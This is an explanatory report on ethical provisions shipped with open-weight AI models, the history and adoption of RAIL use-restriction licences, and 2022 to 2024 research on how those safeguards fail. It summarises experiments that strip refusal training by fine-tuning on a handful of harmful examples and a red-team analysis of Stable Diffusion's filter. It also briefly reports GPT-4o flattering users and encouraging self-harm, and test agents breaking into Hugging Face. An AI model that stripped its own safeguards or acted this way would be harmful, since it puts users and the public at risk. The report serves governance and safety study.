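# Ethical provisions in open AI releases and how they fare against unguarded commercial alternatives

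## What ethical provisions an open AI release can carry

Ethical provisions are the measures a developer ships with an AI model to limit its harmful use. Six are common for models that anyone can download: filtered training data, training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, a separate content filter, licence terms that forbid certain uses, an access check before download, and written documentation. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) counts more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for such downloads, in mid-2025. People disagree about how much the provisions help, because anyone who downloads a model gets a complete working copy that the developer cannot monitor or take back.

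### Weights, fine-tuning and derivatives

A language model is a fairly short program and a very large table of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a guess at the next word fragment. The weights start as random values and are set by training. Software runs text through the model, measures how wrong each guess was, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two Swiss university models, the larger of which has 70 billion weights. The first generation of the family was trained on 15 trillion word fragments. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying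 the trained weights costs almost nothing.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might use a few thousand of its own medical notes, which changes the weights so that the output starts to resemble the notes. A skilled developer can do this on one machine with public tools, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, although fine-tuning the largest open models still takes substantial hardware and expertise. The resulting model is called a derivative, a term that also covers models made by merging two others, compressing one to fit a smaller computer, or editing weights directly. Many people publish their derivatives, and others build further derivatives from those.

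A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Journalists and developers often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong for two reasons. First, most developers who publish weights hold back the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. Second, the licence can disqualify a model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rules out licences that discriminate against fields of endeavour, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. A licence that forbids weapons work fails that test however much else the developer publishes. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues place BLOOM, a model from the research collaboration BigScience, one step short of fully open. Its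 weights, data and code are all public, but they carry use restrictions. A developer who wants a model to be "open source" in the strict sense has to leave use restrictions, one of the six provisions, out of the licence.

### The six provisions

Developers can filter hazardous documents, such as texts on dangerous pathogens, out of the training data before they train a model. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, models acquire most of their core knowledge in the main training run, so knowledge that is missing then tends to stay missing. Downloaders cannot switch filtering off, but they can supply the missing material by fine-tuning the model on it or pasting a document into the conversation. Casper and colleagues read the experiments as showing that removing a whole technical domain can leave a lasting gap,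 while removing toxic text or a narrow scientific topic does not.

Refusal training comes after the main training run. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining such requests. The refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove it, often with a small number of examples. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can only hope to make this laborious. Once one skilled person publishes an uncensored derivative, everyone else can download it.

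An external filter is a second program that checks what goes into the model and what comes out. Meta's Llama Guard 4 labels text and images as safe or unsafe and lists the content categories that unsafe items violate, according to NVIDIA's model catalogue. Meta builds such safeguards into all its demonstration software, according to Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* catalogue page. Someone who runs the weights at home can leave the filter off. Tse and colleagues still think filters are worth shipping, since they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated abusers and give other developers something to build on.

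Licence terms work only through law and conscience. Some developers write the forbidden uses into the licence itself, as in Meta's Llama licences and the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). Others publish a separate use policy alongside a standard licence. Meta's conditions also cover derivatives, and it permits fine-tuning for further languages provided that the use complies with its licence and policy. Only the developer can lawfully relax the terms, but any user can disregard them and anyone who uploads a derivative can leave them out, and the developer may never find out. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives an email address where the public can report violations.

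Publishers on Hugging Face can gate a model so that users must request access before downloading it. Meta's *Hugging Face* guide describes a procedure in which applicants enter personal details, accept the licence and wait up to a few days for a review. The gate for Apertus 1.5 records that the user has agreed to the use policy and gives the developers a way to send updates to deployers. However, anyone who has been granted access can repost the weights elsewhere, and others can then download that copy without going through the gate.

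The last provision is the model card, which describes what a model can do, how its makers tested it and what it is unfit for. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019. Developers sometimes add guidance on using the model. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first generation of the Swiss models, includes a recommended system prompt with a summary of the project's charter of values. A system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of every conversation. Anyone can delete it, and anyone who reposts a model can write a new card or omit the card entirely.

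Developers use these provisions very unevenly. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a model card and 85.0% had an explicit licence. Safety-related content appeared in 75.2%, often as a general disclaimer unsupported by testing. Only 21.2% referred to a use policy.

### One model, three downloaders

Suppose a laboratory releases a mid-sized chat model with all six provisions. It has removed texts on pathogens from the training data and trained the model to decline requests for help with crime. It also supplies a filter program, forbids fraud and harassment in the licence, requires users to fill in a form before downloading, and publishes a careful model card.

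Suppose a hobbyist wants the model for writing crime fiction. She fills in the form, accepts the licence without reading it and loads the weights into a free chat program on her own computer. She doesn't download the filter, which comes separately. She notices the refusal training when the model declines to write a poisoning scene. She doesn't know how to fine-tune a model, but a stranger has posted an uncensored derivative, so she swaps her file for that one. She will probably never know that the data filtering still affects the new model.

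When a company wants a customer-service assistant, its lawyers read the licence and its engineers read the model card and install the filter, because an abusive chatbot would drive away customers. Here the provisions mostly work as the laboratory hoped. The danger is that fine-tuning on harmless support transcripts can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, and no provider is there to catch mistakes. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) covers joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which says that companies running open weights may have to supply the controls a closed provider would otherwise handle, and that they should check by cryptographic signature that the file they received is the one the developer published.

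A fraudster who wants scam letters in bulk can take the weights from a reposted copy, leave the filter off, ignore the licence and the model card, and pick the same uncensored derivative as the hobbyist. Only the data filtering remains, and it doesn't hinder him, because writing a persuasive letter requires nothing that the laboratory took out. If he wanted to grow a pathogen, the missing data would be a real obstacle, at least until he found the papers elsewhere.

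Criminals have used open-weight models. In October 2026, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries, as reported by Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. But Bengio and colleagues expect many people to lack the skill or incentive to strip safeguards, and are concerned about a highly motivated minority.

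### Closed models, and why nobody can recall an open one

With a closed model, the weights stay on machines that the developer or an authorised host controls, so the fraudster would have to send each request to those machines. The provider can check who he is, keep a log, run a filter that he cannot skip, limit his volume and suspend his account. It can also change the model for everybody at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over three million downloads a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it could not have withdrawn the old one.

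A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never recall them, because each download is a separate copy. A hosting site can delete its own copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual abusers. Copies on private disks and other sites remain, however, and their owners do not have to install a corrected version. Anything the developer wants to build into the weights must therefore be there at release.

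Closed models also have weaknesses. Users get past their refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can override its safeguards much as fine-tuning does on an open model. Providers see users' requests but little of what users do with the answers. A closed model also stops being closed if someone steals its weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

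### What open release offers in return

A weak provision is not reason enough to keep the weights private, because open release also has benefits. The same access that lets a criminal remove a model's refusals lets a small team adapt the model to uses that a large company has no commercial reason to serve, such as a minority language or legal drafting. A clinic can run the model on its own premises without sending patient records to anyone. Outside researchers can test the developer's claims, and some work on how models function internally is impossible without the weights. Tse and colleagues add a political benefit, which is that open weights spread the ability to build and govern AI beyond a few firms and countries.

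Open models help defenders as well as attackers. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models, according to Philip Rathle of the database firm Neo4j, in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* There is less evidence on the wider economic value of open models. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight AI itself and argued largely by analogy with open-source software and open science.

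Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a fraudster could get equally good scam letters elsewhere, one more open model adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues accept this measure but warn that many small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

### Four rivals and three ways to fail

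Arguments about ethical provisions usually compare a guarded open model with "the alternative", and the word can mean four quite different products.

An open release with ethical provisions has four kinds of rival. The first is a guarded closed service, where the developer keeps the weights and adds refusal training, filters and account checks. The second is a closed service with looser limits, whose developer has the same technical control but chooses to permit more, such as sexual or violent material that competitors block. The third sells access to an uncensored derivative of an open release, so customers pay for a model that doesn't refuse and need no hardware or skill. The fourth is an open model under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use. Chae and colleagues found permissive licences on 61.4% of their 500 models. Such a model can still have refusal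 training and a model card, and Apertus 1.5 combines Apache 2.0 with a use policy and a gate. Chae and colleagues doubt that a use policy can bind anyone when the licence grants such broad rights.

Whether a customer's switch to a rival model counts against ethical provisions depends on which rival they choose and why. The bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from the closed coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI to Chinese open-weight models and reported a 90% fall in coding costs, according to Cybernews. The guarded closed services lost on price, which is no evidence that the engineers objected to the safeguards. A customer who leaves a guarded open model for a guarded closed one has not rejected ethical provisions either.

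Provisions can fail because someone removes them, as when the stranger in the example trained the refusals away. Researchers can measure this by attacking a safeguard and recording the data, computing and time they needed. Provisions can also fail because users ignore them. The licence was intact when the fraudster broke it, and the filter worked on the hobbyist's download page. Evidence of this comes from surveys of what people publish and from the record of enforcement. Finally, a provision that nobody has broken can fail because products without it outcompete products with it. Users may leave because refusals annoy them or because a company's lawyers dislike an unusual licence, and the developer may respond by dropping the provision from the next release.

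## From 2018: licences that forbid harmful uses

Ethical AI licensing began in 2018, when a small group of computer scientists and lawyers proposed that developers write limits on harmful use into their software licences. The group founded the RAIL initiative a year later. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* says its first licences covered source code and finished programs rather than trained models. The founders worried about developers who released AI without considering its ethics. One of their examples was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of millions of Facebook users, according to the summary of the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*

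OpenAI tried a different approach in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It first published only a much smaller version and withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code, because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November. Staged release gives outsiders time to study a model and prepare for misuse, but it does not limit what people do with the weights once the full model is out. In 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and let researchers use the model only through its own servers.

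Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, presented licensing as a less extreme choice for developers who wanted to share their work and still constrain its use. Companies had published dozens of ethical guidelines by then, but nobody outside the companies could enforce them, and legislation was slow. Developers also could not foresee every use, since the same model design can recognise faces or find tumours in a mammogram, depending on the images it learns from. Under existing law, the owner of a copyright or patent can license the work on certain conditions and sue anyone who breaks them for breach of contract, infringement or both. Contractor and colleagues warned that enforcement then falls to the owner, who has to find the violation and be prepared to go to court.

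### BLOOM and Stable Diffusion

The idea reached large models in 2022. BigScience finished a licence for BLOOM, its 176-billion-parameter language model, in May and released the model that summer. The code was already under ordinary open-source terms, so the licence's restrictions applied only to the weights and anything made from them. In August BigScience published a general version, the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, that any developer could attach to a model.

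Four days later Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion under an adapted version, the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. An earlier licence had allowed only research and had forbidden recipients to pass the weights on, according to the change log *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*. The new one permitted commercial use. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI told distributors to include the licence with every copy and to show it to the end users of any service built on the model. The software included an image filter that was on by default and whose settings users could adjust. Because the model ran on most recent consumer hardware, people outside research laboratories were now downloading a model that came with an ethical licence.

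Meta had meanwhile released several models under licences that also listed forbidden uses but allowed only research. To distinguish the two kinds, the RAIL initiative reserved the word "Open" for licences that require no payment and let people relicense the model and its derivatives as they choose, provided they keep the use restrictions. A letter at the end of the licence's name shows what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code.

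### Inside an OpenRAIL licence

The general licence from BigScience (2022) is five pages long. Clause 2 grants a worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence, free of charge, to copy, sublicense and distribute the model and its derivatives. Clause 3 grants a similar licence for patents. The drafters modelled both grants on permissive open-source licences, but made them subject to the conditions that follow.

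Those conditions also apply to derivatives, which the licence defines to include any model trained on the original's output to perform similarly. Offering the model as an online service counts as distribution, so a company cannot avoid the terms by keeping the weights on its own servers. BigScience claims no rights in the model's output, but users may not put that output to a forbidden use.

An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses. Seven of them are about illegal acts and harmful content:

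- breaking any applicable law
- exploiting or harming minors
- spreading falsehoods in order to harm others
- spreading personal information that could harm someone
- publishing machine-generated content without saying that it is machine-generated
- defaming or harassing people
- impersonating people without their consent

The other six forbid fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, harmful treatment of people based on their social behaviour or predicted personality, manipulation of vulnerable groups, discrimination on legally protected grounds, medical advice, and uses in justice, policing or immigration such as predicting who will commit a crime.

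Some items cover much more than others. The rule on falsehoods applies only if the user means to harm someone, whereas the rule on discrimination also covers uses that have a discriminatory effect, even if the user doesn't intend it. The ban on medical advice has no exception for supervised or accredited systems, so a hospital could use a model under this licence to draft letters but not to interpret a test result. The list omits weapons and malicious software, so the licence forbids them only where the user also breaks a law or one of the listed rules.

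Some early users thought the list went too far. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion started by BigScience member yjernite, a researcher complained that the rule on labelling machine-generated text would affect the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking prose. Having to disclose that a machine wrote the text would defeat the purpose of hiding a message in it. *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for Stable Diffusion, leaves out that rule. It also drops the rule on impersonation, which is strange for an image generator, given that the BigScience licence uses deepfakes as its example. Other items still forbid deepfakes that defame or harass someone.

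Clause 4 requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the same restrictions in their own terms as an enforceable provision, tell recipients about them and provide a copy of the licence. Distributors may add their own terms. The RAIL Initiative's FAQ gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model into a commercial chatbot. The company can sell the chatbot under an ordinary commercial contract, but that contract must include the original restrictions, and so must the contracts of any customer who passes the model on.

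The licence barely covers what happens after a breach. The only right it explicitly ends is the patent grant, which a user loses by filing a patent lawsuit. Clause 7 reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", which is of little use against a downloaded copy. Under the same clause, users are to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Some developers took this as an obligation to install every update, even a worse one, and a later variant, OpenRAIL++-M, omits this provision.

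A developer who discovers a breach therefore has to rely on general contract and copyright law. The RAIL Initiative recommends talking to the user first, since the violation may be a mistake. If that fails, the developer can ask the hosting site to take down an offending derivative, which third parties can also report. The initiative regards a lawsuit as the exception. Lawyers began seriously debating in 2024 whether a court would uphold these terms.

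### The comparison with copyleft

The duty to pass on terms comes from copyleft, a device in free-software licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL). A programmer who distributes a modified GPL program must also release it under the GPL and provide the source code, so that every later user has the same freedom to study, change and share the program as the first. This requirement is enforceable under copyright law, which authors normally use to forbid copying.

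OpenRAIL uses the same mechanism as the GPL to pass on prohibitions. Unlike the GPL, it doesn't require distributors to publish source code, and it lets them put a derivative under a different licence so long as that licence includes the restrictions. The two can conflict because the GPL doesn't let distributors add restrictions of their own. A developer whose project depends on GPL code may therefore be unable to choose an OpenRAIL licence, as McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*.

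The pass-on duty has led at least one group to add restrictions to a licence that it would not otherwise have wanted. The Freedom of Development Project publishes a free-software licence for AI, but it had to write a second edition, the *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*, for people who build on Stable Diffusion. This edition has a section of prohibited uses to make it compatible with Stable Diffusion's terms. In a note at the top, the project warns that this section makes the licence "not a free software license" and recommends it only for Stable Diffusion derivatives.

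### The Llama and Gemma policies

Meta and Google wrote their own licences with use restrictions instead of adopting OpenRAIL. Meta released Llama 2 under its licence in 2023, and Google released Gemma under its own in 2024. Each company listed the forbidden uses in a separate policy on its website. McDuff and several of the same colleagues compared the wording two years later. The BigScience licence forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Meta's policy adds abuse, threats and bullying, and extends to people who promote or facilitate them. Google's policy covers the content itself, and forbids generating text that encourages hatred or helps someone intimidate or insult others. All three would cover an organised campaign of abuse against a journalist, but a single cruel joke about a politician might breach one and not another.

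Meta's policy for Llama 2 also covers subjects that BigScience left out, such as military weapons and controlled substances, and requires developers to tell end users about known dangers of their systems. Meta also kept more power to act on breaches, because the licence lets it terminate the agreement, after which the user must delete the model.

Meta's Llama licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence. OpenRAIL excludes commercial conditions like this because its only limits are supposed to be ethical. People who objected to the Llama licence may have been objecting to its commercial terms, its list of forbidden uses, or both, so the reaction to Llama is poor evidence about ethical clauses on their own.

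### What the authors expected

The RAIL initiative hoped first of all that its licences would deter misuse. Nobody in it claimed that a licence could stop a determined criminal. The OECD's *BigScience OpenRAIL-M License*, an entry in the organisation's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, says the clauses have a deterrent effect before any enforcement, but may not be enough on their own. This deterrence works only on those with something to lose, such as a company whose customers and investors check its contracts.

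Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer who worked on the licences at Hugging Face, put more weight on norms. Few programmers have read the GPL closely, but most know roughly what it requires and consider it bad form to violate it. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, expected use restrictions to become familiar in the same way as they passed from licence to licence. He also thought every distributor in the chain would have the ability, but "not a duty", to enforce them. The licence partly supports him, since its definition of licensor includes people who merely distribute the model. The weakness of his analogy is that anyone can see whether a company has published its source code, as the GPL requires, but a company that uses a language model to screen asylum seekers does so in private.

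Developers could still hope that, if they did find a serious misuse, the licence would give them grounds for a complaint or a lawsuit, which a permissive licence would not. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licensing, sympathised but noted that some people never read terms, lawyers cost money, and the most a developer can win from a penniless violator may be a promise to stop. Mitchell did not conclude that the terms were pointless. He complained that developers who chose the licence wanted something between perfect enforcement of the list of forbidden uses and the complete legal comfort that an MIT licence gives an abuser, and that it was hard to tell where in between the text had put them.

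Giada Pistilli, the principal ethicist at Hugging Face and a supporter of the licences, told Analytics India Magazine that OpenRAIL was one governance tool within a broader framework and would not succeed on its own.

### Whether a licence with forbidden uses can be open

RAIL licences fail the Open Source Initiative's definition because they limit fields of use. The older free-software movement also rejects such limits, and the first of its four freedoms is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Defenders of the principle point out that a modern program can combine hundreds of components by different authors because none of those authors gets a say in what the program is for. If each author attached a moral code, someone would have to read and reconcile them all.

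The RAIL team does not contest the definition, and its FAQ states in capital letters that these are not open source licences. The team still calls them "open" because people can reuse, adapt, sell and redistribute the models for any purpose the licence does not forbid. It adds that the standard open-source licences were written for code and fit weights and datasets awkwardly. McDuff and colleagues also stress that many research teams cannot afford to have a custom agreement drafted, so they must choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it. If a use restriction persuades a nervous laboratory to publish, the public gains a model that it would not otherwise have had.

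Two founders of RAIL were among the speakers at the Open Source Initiative's webinar on the question. Some at the webinar argued that "open source" should keep its meaning and that restricted models should have another name, such as "responsible source". In an assessment on the website of the software company Sonar, a licensing lawyer agreed that OpenRAIL was not open by the official definition, but thought it could still become the most important licence of the next three to five years. The lawyer urged open-source advocates to help improve it.

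Both sides therefore agree that OpenRAIL licences are not open source, but they disagree about whether the use restrictions are worth the drawbacks. The RAIL Initiative accepts that nobody can release a derivative of an OpenRAIL model under a true open-source licence, and that switching a popular model from permissive terms may drive some users away. Whether the restrictions are justified depends on how much misuse they prevent, and the definition of open source has no bearing on that.

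### How many models carry the restrictions

Adoption counts come from Hugging Face, where each model has its own page, called a repository, and the uploader can select a licence from a list. Researchers download these licence labels in bulk. The table shows the share of repositories that have any licence.

| Date | Repositories under RAIL licences | Share of licensed repositories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
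| September 2022 | 209 | 1% | McDuff and colleagues (2024) |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% | McDuff and colleagues (2024) |
| April 2023 | over 8,000 | not given | RAIL Initiative |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% | McDuff and colleagues (2024) |
| 2025 | roughly 78,000 (calculated from the share) | 12.1% | McDuff and colleagues (2025) |

The April 2023 figure is the movement's own tally, from the RAIL Initiative's *Adoption of RAIL Licenses*. The last row comes from McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025). *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* examined 1.7 million repositories and found a licence on almost 650,000 of them. Of those, 61.5% had open-source licences.

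The number of models under these licences has grown, which McDuff and colleagues describe as increasing adoption. But the share of models under them fell by half in little more than a year, because uploads under other licences grew much faster. In 2024 the researchers counted 3,566 repositories under the Llama 2 licence separately, while in 2025 they stopped distinguishing RAIL licences from others with use restrictions. If the later figure includes Llama and similar models, the share under the original RAIL licences has fallen further than the table shows.

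These numbers also overstate how many people chose an ethical licence. Text-to-image models were the most common kind under RAIL terms in January 2024, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and uploads the result must keep its restrictions, so the upload counts as another adoption. In 2024, RAIL licences ranked second by number of repositories but fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons. The licence listed on a model's page also doesn't show whether anyone obeys it.

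### Which uses people forbid, and the case for standard wording

For their 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues also collected 77 clauses from seven licences and found that they contained 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most addressed privacy. They differed on medicine and the military. The licence for Falcon, a language model from Abu Dhabi, had noticeably fewer restrictions than the others.

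The researchers put a licence generator online in March 2024 to see what developers would choose. Users select the type of licence, what it will cover and which of 15 optional restrictions to add. Ten others are compulsory, including bans on weaponry, disinformation and bots that do not identify themselves. By May 2025 people had created 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. More than half covered models and nearly half covered source code, and the most popular type restricted use to research.

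None of the optional clauses was very popular. A ban on intentionally deceiving others came first, at 25%, followed by defamation and harassment at 24% and breaking the law at 23%. Bans on activities that risk death or bodily harm were near the bottom, at 13% to 14%. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers find it hard to imagine a text generator causing physical injury. The two optional military clauses may have scored low, at 17% and 16%, because every licence from the generator already bans weaponry and warfare. The generator includes the compulsory clauses in every licence, so their presence is not evidence that developers agree on them.

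McDuff and colleagues want standard wording because small differences between licences burden the people who have to read them. They interviewed four developers who had released prominent projects under such licences. One said that licensing was "not our expertise" and that the team lacked the resources for it. Another thought that users would struggle to tell one modified licence from the next. Combining two models is harder still, because the result probably has to satisfy the stricter set of terms, and it can take a lawyer to work out which set is stricter. Creative Commons solved a similar problem for photographs and texts with a handful of fixed licences and a tool for choosing among them. McDuff and colleagues propose "standardized customization", in which developers choose their own restrictions from a shared list of clauses with fixed wording. A medical project, for example, could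 then have its own rules without drafting new clauses.

Standard text would also make licences easier for software to find and compare. Developers now publish them in plain-text, web or word-processor formats, often in files named only "LICENSE". The standards body IEEE has published a standard for responsible AI licences, but large developers have tended to write their own. Stability AI, which did more than anyone to spread OpenRAIL, had its own Stability AI Community License (2024) by July 2024.

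Monitoring compliance is much harder than counting licences. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues found tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking" and suggested public channels for complaints and hidden marks that would identify a model or its output. Existing scanners can detect RAIL-licensed code in a company's product, but not whether the company is using it to decide who gets a loan.

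## 2022 to 2024: built-in safeguards prove easy to remove

Unlike a licence, which works only on people who choose to obey it, filters and refusal training were supposed to work on everyone because they came with the model itself. From 2022, researchers tested what happened to these safeguards once outsiders had the model files. Within two years they had shown that anyone with modest skills could remove most of the safeguards for very little money, and that some users did so unintentionally.

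### Stable Diffusion's separate filter

After Stable Diffusion generates a picture, a safety filter converts it into a list of numbers that describes its content and compares that list with stored lists for 17 forbidden concepts. If the picture comes too close to any of them, the user sees a black image. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, had to work this out from the public code, because the filter was undocumented and its developers had supplied the 17 concepts only as numbers.

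The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concerned nudity and sex. Three further concepts, all depictions of children, made the check stricter when a picture resembled them. The filter had no rule against violence or gore, even when the victim was a child. It also blocked innocent pictures. When the researchers asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts, but none when they asked for Joe Biden.

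The developers conceded that the filter was far from perfect, and said they had disguised the list to spare users from explicit content. Stability AI announced a limited release for researchers on 10 August 2022 and published the model for everyone on 22 August. The filter was added to the software only three days before the public release.

The main problem was that anyone running the model at home could leave the filter out, and better coverage would not have solved that. Rando and colleagues thought that removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent much more misuse than any check on the output.

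### Modified image models and child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and has it taken down, received its first reports of AI-generated material in 2023. That September it studied a single dark-web forum, and its report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted there in one month. Analysts picked out the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal under UK law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough to fall under the law on indecent photographs.

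Dan Sexton, the foundation's chief technology officer, said that Stable Diffusion was the only AI product being discussed on the forum, according to Telegraph.ng's *AI-created child sexual abuse images ‘threaten to overwhelm internet’*. The model's licence and criminal law both forbid exploiting minors, but neither had any visible effect on these users, who could legally download everything they needed and generate images offline, where nobody could detect them.

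Some offenders also made modified versions of the model that reproduce the faces and bodies of real victims in new images, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true*. The foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that by December 2025 analysts had found 202 modified models on one dark-web forum, several of which reproduced identified victims or child actors. One survivor, whom the foundation calls Olivia, is now in her twenties. Offenders have been giving away models trained on images of her abuse as a small child.

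Later releases of Stable Diffusion did not replace the earlier ones. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said people making explicit material involving children overwhelmingly preferred the older versions, which anyone could still obtain, TribLive reported. Offenders also immediately began using several open video models released in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos that year, up from 13 in 2024.

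These counts cover only what analysts can see, and AI-generated material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery they handle. The figures for one forum in 2023 and for the whole of 2025 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate. The foundation has strong evidence that offenders favour open models, but much less evidence of how many of them a sturdier filter would have stopped, because offline use leaves no record of whether a filter was on.

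### The fine-tuning experiments of 2023

Safeguards in language models seemed harder to remove, because refusal training changes the weights themselves and anyone who downloads the model gets the refusals with it. Meta had put the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 through five rounds of training on about 100,000 examples. In October 2023, two research groups published tests of whether such refusals survived further training.

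Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo would help with uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories taken from the two companies' policies. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the researchers reported the share that scored 5.

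Before fine-tuning, that share was 0.3% for Llama 2 and 1.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised it to 50.0% and 88.8%, respectively, and fine-tuning on 100 raised it to 80.0% and 91.8%. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten examples cost less than 20 cents.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested more models, eight open-weight ones from five organisations in the United States, China and Abu Dhabi. They fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples, using about an hour on one graphics processor. They then asked 200 questions about crime, hate speech and malicious software, subjects they had kept out of the fine-tuning examples. The original models answered between 0% and 25.5% of these questions, and the altered ones answered between 98.0% and 99.5%. After fine-tuning on only 50 examples, the larger Llama 2 model answered 93.0%.

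The second group's rates are higher partly because it counted every harmful question that a model answered, while Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the worst grade. This difference hardly affects the main result that a hundred examples could undo safeguards trained with a hundred thousand.

The altered models also stayed useful. Yang and colleagues ran them through six standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading. The larger Llama 2 model averaged 55.8 before and 55.1 after, and the other seven changed about as little. The training examples were all single questions in English, but the change also affected answers in other languages. The altered Llama 2 answered 98.5% of the harmful questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each.

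Neither study measured whether a criminal could have used the answers. A confident, detailed reply about malicious software scores high for harm even if the code would not run. The models of 2023 were also fairly weak, and researchers who attacked similar models a year later still described the likely consequences as modest. They were worried about what would happen when refusals could be removed as easily from more capable models.

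### Refusals lost by accident

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the same two models on data with no harmful purpose. Alpaca and Dolly are popular collections of everyday instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is used to train models to discuss pictures. They used the officially recommended settings for Llama 2 and trained on each collection once, as a careful company might.

| Model | Harmless data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
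|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly from those in the deliberate attacks because each collection came with its own system prompt. The losses were much smaller than after deliberate removal, and both models still refused most requests. But refusals on malicious software, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than the rest, and someone who fine-tunes a chatbot for a school has no particular reason to check whether it still refuses to help with fraud.

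Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations. Training on new material can overwrite what a model learned earlier, a well-known problem. Being helpful can also conflict with being harmless, so thousands of examples of compliance may push a model towards complying with everything. Mixing some refusals into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to around 20%, still several times the original rate.

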